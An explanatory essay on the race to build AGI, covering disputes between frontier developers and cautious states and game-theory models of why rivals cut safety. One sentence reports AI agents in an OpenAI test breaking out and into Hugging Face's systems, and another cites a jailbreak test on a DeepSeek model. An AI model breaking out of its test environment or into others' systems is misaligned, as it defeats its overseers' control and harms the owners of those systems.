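# The race to build AGI: fast developers, cautious states and the dispute over who benefits

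## Who wants speed, who wants caution, and why they disagree

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A small number of companies in the United States and China are racing to build it. Large AI companies have argued that the world should have AGI soon because its potential benefits outweigh the danger. Most countries have no company in the race, so their governments share any risk from the technology but have little influence over how it is built. Many of them worry that they will fall permanently behind. The number of leaders who raised concerns about AI around the United Nations General Assembly rose from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

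### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary, and some people in the industry avoid the term. Dario Amodei, who heads the US company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" to mean roughly the same thing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that AI is surpassing people in "domain after domain", so disagreement about whether AGI has arrived may be about wording.

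Superintelligence goes further than AGI and means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In October 2025 a group of scientists, policymakers and actors called for a halt to work on it until someone could show it to be safe and controllable, as Axios reported in *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025).

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains such models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a study of AI outside the military, defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. The frontier therefore advances as the technology improves, so a country that is behind cannot catch up by building a model as good as last year's best.

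Compute is short for computational resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term to cover the hardware, software and infrastructure needed to build and run AI, which in practice means a very large number of specialised chips in data centres. Because compute is expensive and physical, outsiders can estimate who has how much of it more easily than they can with talent or ideas.

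Race dynamics arise when each competitor moves faster, or takes less care, because it fears that others will get there first. If competition keeps wearing away precautions, the result is a race to the bottom, which can happen even if nobody wants it. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, likens the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each follow their own interest both end up worse off. Neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage, but a company that presses on may lose control of what it builds.

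Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, so that progress speeds itself up. As Martin describes it, models would build their own successors without needing people to adjust them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry and was the main reason AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

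Much of the dispute depends on that last idea. In most technologies, followers can catch up by copying, often for less than the leader spent. But if the leader's AI is doing the research, a lead of a few months might widen. First place would then be worth more to the companies and governments that could win it, and the countries at the back would have more reason to expect to stay there. The size of this effect is still uncertain, since even an automated researcher needs chips and time to run experiments.

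### The parties at the end of 2026

The US developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI lead the field. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind. In January 2026 Amodei described China as "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and as the country most likely to overtake it (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). This is the first report from the panel, a body of experts that the General Assembly created in 2025. Companies in the same two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

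The US and Chinese governments have their own place in this dispute because they can bind these companies by law more directly than anyone else can. Their aims only partly match those of the companies or of other governments. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the US representative at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026 stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty, while the European Union's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Nighat Dad, who has advised the United Nations on AI, told the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and their few host governments.

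About 190 of the United Nations' 193 member states remain. The cautious states are those of the 190 that ask for testing, oversight or a slower pace, and their fears differ with their size and wealth.

Small rich countries such as Norway, Finland and Singapore can afford AI, but they mostly lack a way to check it or influence how it develops. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, don't have the technical expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, a speech in London, Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, said that Europe's freedom will depend on capacity, competition and control. She was worried about whether Europe can still make its own decisions, rather than whether Europeans will have good software.

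Middle powers, such as Canada, Germany and France, are countries other than the United States and China that have some influence in AI through a large market, a place in the supply chain, money or diplomacy. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) describes a dilemma for such economies. If they adopt foreign frontier systems, they depend on the states that control them and are exposed to data theft and to a supplier that restricts its service or keeps its best capabilities for itself. Limiting their use of AI instead risks leaving them irreversibly behind, both economically and militarily. The memo proposes that mid-sized economies pool their resources and build frontier models together. Some governments already had reason to take the risk of losing access seriously. In June 2026, amid concern over new US export controls, European leaders at the G7 summit of large rich democracies asked the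 United States to share access to its latest models (The National, 2026).

Developing countries fear that they will benefit less from AI and be less protected from its harms. The United Nations panel found that adoption in the global South lags far behind the North, and that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African and Caribbean languages. Many of these governments are also new to the discussion. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, 2026).

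He was speaking in November 2026 at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, hosted by the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley. She said that small states often get no chance to give their view on rules that affect them. An interviewer asked her whether Barbados should be able to block a developer's models in an emergency, and whether the developer should pay for the damage if one of its AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) broke into a Barbadian bank. Mottley said yes to both, and argued that a buyer's right to stop should be a condition of the sale. Barbados has too little purchasing power to impose such a condition easily by itself, which is part of why small states take these demands to the United Nations.

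The groups overlap slightly and sometimes act together. For example, leaders of Singapore, Canada and Kenya were among the signatories of the September 2026 appeal that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### The two positions

One argument for speed is that delay would harm people. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his own father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If he is even roughly right, each year of delay means the deaths of patients who could have been saved, and who had no say in the delay, just as nobody has a say in the race. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has already predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over three million researchers use the results. Faster growth would also make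 poor countries richer, provided it reached them. Another argument is that someone else will build AGI if careful developers hold back. Martin reports a belief in the industry that someone will sooner or later invent whatever it is possible to invent. On that view, if careful developers hold back, they only let worse actors take the lead, perhaps an authoritarian government, and deprive everyone of the AI that might best defend against dangerous AI.

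The case for caution starts with the people who bear the risk. The United Nations panel warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI don't yet exist, and that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage may lead to catastrophe. A farmer in Kenya shares that danger without having agreed to it, and has no vote in the countries that could reduce it. The likely gains are shared much less widely than the risk. Wealth from AI development goes to a few firms and countries, while most states depend on systems they can't build, inspect or audit. Guterres called the shift of power from states to a small number of companies and people "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". If recursive self-improvement then locks in the early lead, the gap between rich and poor will sustain itself, and those behind won't be able to close it later. That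 loss would be permanent, whereas a delayed cure would still help those alive to receive it.

Both arguments rest on harm to people who did not consent and on losses that nobody can reverse, so neither consideration settles the matter by itself. Part of the disagreement is factual and depends on whether a rival would take the lead and how long a delay anyone is proposing. Amodei thinks that delaying critical levels of AI capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on safety work. A delay of that length would cause far smaller losses than a ban lasting decades, and the strongest objections to "stopping AI" are objections to such a ban.

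The other part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Someone can accept that AGI's total benefits to the world exceed its expected harm, and still object that a few companies are taking the risk on behalf of eight billion people and would keep much of the gain. Comparing total benefits and harms doesn't address who was entitled to decide.

Some of the disagreement also arises because people use "speed" for both the advance of frontier AI and the spread of existing AI to people who don't have it. Cautious states often want to slow the advance but speed up the spread. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the Bridgetown summit urged support for keeping frontier models under human control. They also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level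 of computing power. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, took a similar position there. The cures and growth that companies promise depend on both kinds of speed, since a new treatment helps patients in Bridgetown only if it reaches a clinic there.

### Where the simple picture fails

The dispute divides only roughly into fast companies and cautious small states, because some of the most important people on the company side also want caution. Amodei is the obvious example. In September 2026 he called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and oversight can keep up, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI supported the idea within a day, as Martin notes. Pressure had also been building inside the companies, where more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international way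 of slowing AI down, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to share, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026).

Amodei still does not oppose building AGI. He calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and says that authoritarian states must not get there first. Financial pressure may also limit how far a company can act on a call to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and Martin sees the likely market reaction as a strong incentive against slowing down. Guterres also warned that voluntary pauses won't solve the problem if companies make them in isolation and nobody can verify them,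 according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Among the states, Finland and Canada are a good counterexample. In April 2026 Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, agreed to expand computing capacity for AI and to explore working together on frontier models, with safety as a design principle, according to a summary by the AI Governance Tracker. Five months later both men signed the call for control of such models. The two acts are consistent if one accepts the dilemma in the Uppsala memo, that a government that can't make others slow down has more reason to want a capable model of its own. Other governments may find this less reassuring, because every new frontier project gives them one more competitor to watch. States also don't all want the same pace. Some countries, as Stokel-Walker observes, gain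 more than others from faster AI development.

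## A game model of why rivals speed up

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers apply it to the AGI race to understand why people who say they fear the technology keep speeding it up. These people may be insincere, but game theory can also explain how a race happens when every player understands the danger and is honest about it.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, to which Martin likened the position of Anthropic and OpenAI. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at RAND, a US research organisation. Two suspects sit in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. A choice is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the other player does. An outcome is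 a Nash equilibrium if no player would gain by switching alone.

### RAND's two-country game

Seventy-five years later, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also from RAND, showed when the AGI race has this structure. The players are two countries, most obviously the United States and China. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The model assumes that both choose once and at the same time, that they agree about the benefits and dangers, and that exactly one of them will get AGI first.

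Being first is worth *A*. Coming second is worth *B*, because the second country can still adopt the technology. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, which is between zero and a half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the danger of misuse, loss of control over AI, or conflict between great powers.

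Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. A country that accelerates raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to it on average, but it also brings the cost *c* on itself. So it accelerates if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the rival is already accelerating, the country incurs *c* whatever it does, so accelerating is always better. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma whenever the inequality holds.

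Abraham and colleagues use only letters in their model. As an illustration, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.1, accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 32.

| | Shared cost of 20 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 72 for it, 8 for the other | 52 for it, −12 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 40 each | 20 each |

With a cost of 20, both countries accelerate and get 40, although each would get 60 if both held back. With a cost of 40, a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to do the same, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, since a country that holds back alone gets −12 instead of 20. Game theorists call this a coordination game because each player wants to match the other, and the difficulty is getting both to choose restraint. With these numbers,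 a country should hold back only if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will.

Because of that need for confidence, Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until coordination rests on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that both sides know the risks, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. It isn't enough for US officials to be alarmed if they doubt that Chinese officials are too. The two governments would also need some way to check on each other.

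A single choice is a crude model of a race that lasts years, so the report adds a version with many rounds. In each round AGI either arrives or doesn't, and if it doesn't, both countries collect the ordinary returns from their AI industries. Restraint is easier to sustain in this version, because a country that accelerates can expect its rival to do the same from then on. That threat works only if both countries expect later rounds. If they knew which round was the last, neither could be punished for accelerating in it, so both would accelerate then, and therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the end date is unknown, restraint can last if careful development brings good returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. As AGI gets closer, these returns matter less and the final prize matters more. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to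 speed up its own development, restraint may be harder to sustain now than it was a few years ago. Governments that plan to coordinate once the danger is obvious would be doing so when the temptation to accelerate is greatest.

Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the one-shot game, even a very large cost doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second fast country added to the danger, holding back would sometimes be the better reply even to a rival that races. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this. They also assume that governments set the pace, but in practice companies set much of it. *A* is the same at either pace, so nobody in the model gains from AGI merely arriving sooner, although earlier cures are among the companies' main reasons for speed. The model also leaves out countries that can't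 race at all.

### How much safety a race uses up

A model with only two speeds also leaves out degrees of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model that lets each team choose any level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each of the *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

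Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Like the gap between *A* and *B* in RAND's game, enmity measures how much worse it is to lose than to win.

In the simplest version nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety slightly has a slightly better chance of winning, but it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

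*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

with a maximum of 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, and so does doubling the enmity, as long as safety is below that maximum. The number of teams matters because a team in a crowded race seldom expects to win, so it seldom expects to be the one whose missing precautions cause the disaster.

What the teams know also changes the chance of disaster. The table gives that chance when *μ* is 1.5, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

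| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real developers, so these results aren't forecasts, but they show how information can affect safety. The model is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak compensates by cutting precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so it takes fewer precautions when the race is close.

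Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others. Leading developers don't obviously fit this description, since they know a good deal about each other from their published models. So the usual result probably applies to them, which is a reason to merge projects where possible. By the same reasoning, a new frontier project set up by middle powers could add to the danger even if its founders were careful, and several national projects would add more than a shared one.

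### An invented race with a bystander

This example, with invented numbers, combines these ideas and includes a country that isn't racing. Two developers each choose Fast or Careful. The chance of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 25% if both are fast. If only one is fast, it wins 90% of the time. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 100 and the loser 20. In a disaster everyone gets −100.

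If both developers are careful, each expects 60 from the prizes if things go well, which has a 95% chance of happening, so its payoff is 0.95 × 60 − 5 = 52. If only one is fast, its expected payoff is 0.85 × 92 − 15 = 63.2. The other payoffs are calculated in the same way, and the table shows what the first developer gets.

| | The other is careful | The other is fast |
|---|---|---|
| First developer is careful | 52 | 8.8 |
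| First developer is fast | 63.2 | 20 |

Fast is better in both columns, so it is the dominant strategy. Both developers choose it and end up with 20 instead of 52. Although both care about avoiding disaster, each accepts ten extra percentage points of risk because it would otherwise lose the race.

The model can also include a third country that can't race. It gets 10 if all goes well, perhaps from cheaper medicines and software, and −100 in a disaster, like everyone else. Its expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 5 = 4.5 if both developers are careful and 0.75 × 10 − 25 = −17.5 if both are fast. The fast race still leaves the developers better off than no AGI, which counts as zero, so they can truthfully say that the benefits outweigh the risks for them. The third country would be better off with no AGI than with a fast race, even if it agrees with the developers on every probability. It would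 need a payoff of more than 33.3 when things go well to gain from the fast race, but only a little over 5 if both developers are careful.

The race depends on the gap between the prizes. If the total stays at 120 but the winner gets 70 and the loser 50, two careful developers still expect 52 each. A lone fast developer now expects only 0.85 × 68 − 15 = 42.8, so neither gains by speeding up alone. If the other developer is fast, staying careful brings 29.2 and speeding up brings 20. Being careful is now the better choice whatever the other developer does, even though the dangers are unchanged and neither developer has become more responsible. Sharing the gains can therefore weaken the race as well as make its results fairer.

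The prizes don't have to be nearly equal for this to happen. In the example, the race ends once the gap between them falls below about 47, which would take a transfer of roughly 17 from the winner to the loser. A transfer to countries that aren't racing also works, because it makes winning less valuable, but it would have to reach about 39 before Careful dominated. A promise to share with the world could therefore slow developers down, but only if it took a large part of the winner's prize. A modest fund for poorer countries would make the outcome fairer without slowing the race.

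### Would a worse disaster stop the race?

Many people assume that a big enough danger would restrain the racers, as fear of retaliation restrained the nuclear powers. In the invented example, if everyone lost more than 212 in a disaster instead of 100, Careful would indeed be the dominant strategy, even with the original prizes.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite result. Tan looks at a later moment, when the race is under way and two players must decide whether to deploy an AGI that may not be safe. The AGI is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability *π*. The player who deploys first is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share *S* of the value. If the AGI is unsafe, each suffers a loss *D*. The expected payoffs are:

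leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player rushes to deploy once the payoff from leading exceeds the payoff from following, which happens when *V* reaches *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*). The size of the disaster doesn't affect this threshold, because the disaster term, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both payoffs.

*D* does affect whether deployment is worthwhile at all. The leader expects a profit only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a loss. If *I* is 10, *π* is 0.5, *S* is zero and *D* is 100, the region runs from 20 to 120. Raising *D* to 1,000 extends the upper limit to 1,020. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a short version of the argument, that everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner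 gets the prize.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on what happens when a player waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival immediately deploys a system that is just as likely to fail, so waiting doesn't improve safety. In the invented example, each developer's speed adds ten percentage points to the danger, so restraint by one makes everyone safer, and the size of the disaster matters again. Which model is more accurate probably depends on how close the developers are to AGI. Years before AGI, a developer that slows down takes some pressure off its rival and gives safety research more time. In the last weeks, a pause might only change whose system is deployed first. Tan similarly distinguishes the RAND game, in which players can still decide whether to start racing, from his own, in which they are already racing.

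His model also covers developers who believe they are more careful than their rivals. For them the disaster doesn't cancel out, because they think letting the rival go first is more dangerous. This raises the value of going first by *D* multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If a developer thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, a disaster of 100 adds 10, and a disaster of 1,000 adds 100. The people who fear AGI most can therefore have the strongest incentive to hurry. If both developers think they are the more careful one, both speed up, even though at least one of them is wrong.

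Tan considers two remedies. The first is to require a deposit from the leader, who would lose it for deploying a system without an independent safety certificate. To match the full harm to both players, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of global ruin. Tan admits nobody could pay that, but a smaller deposit would still help. The second is to share the prize. Equal shares would remove the incentive to rush, and with the first set of numbers above (*D* at 100) the follower would need about 45% of the prize. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an advance commitment to distribute part of any extreme profits from AI. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends the idea into a voluntary scheme that would fund itself from the gains of the race and spend the money on faster safety research.

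The algebra leaves out whether the winner would keep a promise to share. In Tan's winner-takes-all case, the first country to get AGI dominates the other completely, so it could refuse to share. A rival that foresees this will not slow down in return for the promise. Sharing works best if the loser keeps enough strength to enforce the deal, or if the goods change hands before anyone has won.

### Is racing in the racers' own interest?

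Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing would gain a country less than the racers suppose. They criticise racing as a policy of national self-interest and leave aside whether it is fair to anyone else. They start from a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If neither races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. The paper then changes these payoffs in three steps.

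The first change to the game lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing raises several risks. Solving alignment, the problem of making AI act as its designers intend, would not remove them all, though advocates of speed often rely on it. Someone could still use an obedient AGI to seize power, a country that feared defeat could still attack first, and people could still gradually hand control to AI because their competitors had done so. Laws and treaties against such dangers take time that a race doesn't allow. Safety testing is also much less useful when competition keeps developers from stopping after they learn that an AI model is dangerous.

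Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. The higher value was based on the assumption that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. They doubt that being slightly ahead would be enough. A rival could also steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. Recursive self-improvement might widen the lead quickly, but they argue that it would also raise the chance that nobody controls the resulting system, in which case no country would have the advantage.

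Finally, the paper raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, since countries that aren't racing can do safety research together and agree on rules. It also considers deterrence, in which each side threatens to disable any project that pulls ahead, but expresses doubts about it because it could lead to war.

The remaining game is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so each hunts the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same. Mutual restraint, like catching the stag, is the best outcome for both countries, so neither would want to break it.

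Much of the argument depends on that last change. After the first two, a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. So doubts about the prize and worries about the danger don't by themselves make restraint the better choice. That takes the extra benefit of cooperation, which a country can't count on before it has a partner. Even in the final game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a good case that both countries would be better off if neither raced. They have not shown that a country should hold back when it expects its rival to race, and they take no position on what it should do if it were certain that its rival would race.

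With the modelers' final numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in three. But the modelers warn readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, and the order doesn't determine how much confidence is needed. If the payoff for the country left behind is changed from 0 to −10, the order stays the same but the required confidence rises to about 85%. Two officials could accept every step of the argument and still disagree, because one thinks losing the race would be a disappointment and the other thinks it would end their country's independence. Advocates of racing and their critics probably disagree mainly over how bad losing would be, which the models take as an input.

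### When a rival's intentions are unknown

An advocate of racing can reply that states can't get such confidence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* and similar writings by company leaders, the feared rival is an authoritarian state whose plans outsiders can't read. Sarah Kreps gives this worry a firmer basis in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays. She points out that states could count missiles during the Cold War, whereas progress in AI lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't easily inspect. A state that can't tell whether its rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself tends to assume the worst and build up its own strength. The rival sees this and does the same. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can start a race that neither country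 wants.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that intentions aren't fixed. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race, so believing that a race is inevitable can cause one. In 2025 they thought that no full race between states had begun, since governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced AI and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the claim that China is racing almost entirely to people and groups linked to the United States. They also note that the US government has allowed some advanced Nvidia chips to go to China, which would be surprising in an all-out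 race.

This is useful evidence against treating a Chinese race as a known fact. It doesn't show that China is holding back, because a government that was racing might well keep quiet about it, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to public behaviour. It is also weak evidence about the companies, which can race each other even if their governments don't. But it does shift the burden of proof to those who favour racing, who need some reason to think that the rival would race anyway. Ignorance about the rival's plans isn't such a reason. Whether ignorance could still justify racing depends again on how bad a wrong guess would be.

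Kreps draws a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. If the dangerous period is the one before AGI, when nobody knows what anyone else has, it might be safer to get through it quickly and openly. In the same collection, Miles Brundage objects that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security, as he thinks AI companies already do. The game models support Brundage more than Kreps. Her proposal requires both speed and openness, but competitors have a much stronger incentive to be fast than to be open. She grants that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't.

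The effect of openness also depends on what is revealed. In the RAND game, a country benefits from knowing what pace its rival has chosen, because it can then hold back without fear of being cheated. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams usually become more reckless when they learn how capable the others are. Tan finds that both effects can occur in one race. A leader that sees its rival is far behind can take time over safety, but a rival that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. An inspector would avoid some of that danger by reporting only whether each side was keeping to agreed limits, but could add to it by publishing a ranking of the contestants.

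## The companies' argument that the benefits outweigh the risks

In the game models, the value of winning is an assumption. The companies explain in their own writings why they think it is so high. They argue that powerful AI would bring enormous gains in medicine and economic growth, that each year of delay means deaths it could have prevented, that somebody will build it anyway, and that things will go better if careful developers in democracies build it first. No company document lays out the argument in quite this form, and company leaders disagree about parts of it.

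### What the companies expect to gain

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) gives the most detailed account of the benefits. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" but says it would still be held back because cells grow at their own pace, some data don't exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly.

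Amodei thinks these limits matter less in biology than most biologists suppose. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. To Amodei this suggests a shortage of talented researchers. He thinks AI could therefore raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten years. He doubts that it could fit a century into a single year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others. He thinks the results could include a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths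 and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

Amodei calls this forecast guesswork, and his five to ten years begin only once such AI exists. The forecast also depends on new treatments getting through testing quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he notes that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, which he expects AI-designed drugs to overwhelm. He wants quicker approval for medicines and stricter control of frontier AI. This combination is sensible, and it weakens the case for hurrying AGI. A year saved in drug approval brings a cure forward by as much as a year saved in AI development, and although faster approval may let through some bad drugs, it doesn't put everyone's life at risk.

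### What a year of delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is 62 million a year. If AI would prevent most of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to tens of millions more deaths. Amodei says he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years earlier.

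The figure of 62 million deaths a year is an upper limit. A delay would lead to that many deaths only if the AI works as hoped, its medicines reach everyone at once, and slower work on frontier models holds back medicine by a full year. Existing AI would keep helping drug researchers during a slowdown, as AlphaFold does now. But even a tenth of the figure would be more than six million deaths a year, so anyone who proposes a delay needs to explain what it would achieve.

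### "Someone else will build it"

The author Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that governments could not stop superhuman AI even if they were in "deadly fear" of it. In a passage quoted in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, he wrote that advances bring such an advantage that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Amodei wrote in 2024 that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because market forces drive it. By January 2026, according to Quartz's summary, he thought the prize was so attractive that nobody inside the race could be trusted to slow it down.

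OpenAI used a version of this argument against regulation. In March 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, submitted the company's proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan. He counted 781 AI bills before US state legislatures that year and argued that such laws would burden American companies and be harder to enforce against Chinese ones. DeepSeek had just released a strong model called R1, which he took as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI therefore asked Washington to protect companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they joined a voluntary federal partnership. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent years asking for regulation. According to TIME, the Action Plan released in July granted many of the leading companies' wishes and did not mention AGI.

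The argument that "someone else will build it" makes slowing down pointless only if others would build AGI just as soon, not if they would merely build it eventually. A single US company has rivals a few months behind it, so its restraint may change little. The United States as a whole may have more time. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that US export controls on chips have held Chinese developers back, and that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If that is right, American developers could together spend a year on safety without losing first place.

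Companies that make this argument also risk double counting. If someone else would build AGI anyway, someone else would also deliver the cures. A company can't credit its own work for the cures while saying the danger would have come anyway. It can claim only that it makes AGI arrive somewhat sooner, and perhaps that it would handle it better than a rival would. An earlier arrival brings forward the danger along with the cures, and Amodei concedes that a company in the lead "accelerates the field". The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the company would handle AGI better.

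### Why Anthropic wants democracies to lead

In *2028*, Anthropic argues that the country where the most capable AI first appears will shape the rules for its use. Authoritarian governments have so far needed large numbers of people for surveillance and repression. AI could do that work instead, which would remove one of the few limits on such governments. New models would also bring military advantages within weeks of their arrival. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese developer had reached that level first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it.

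Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take less care with safety. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In a US government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

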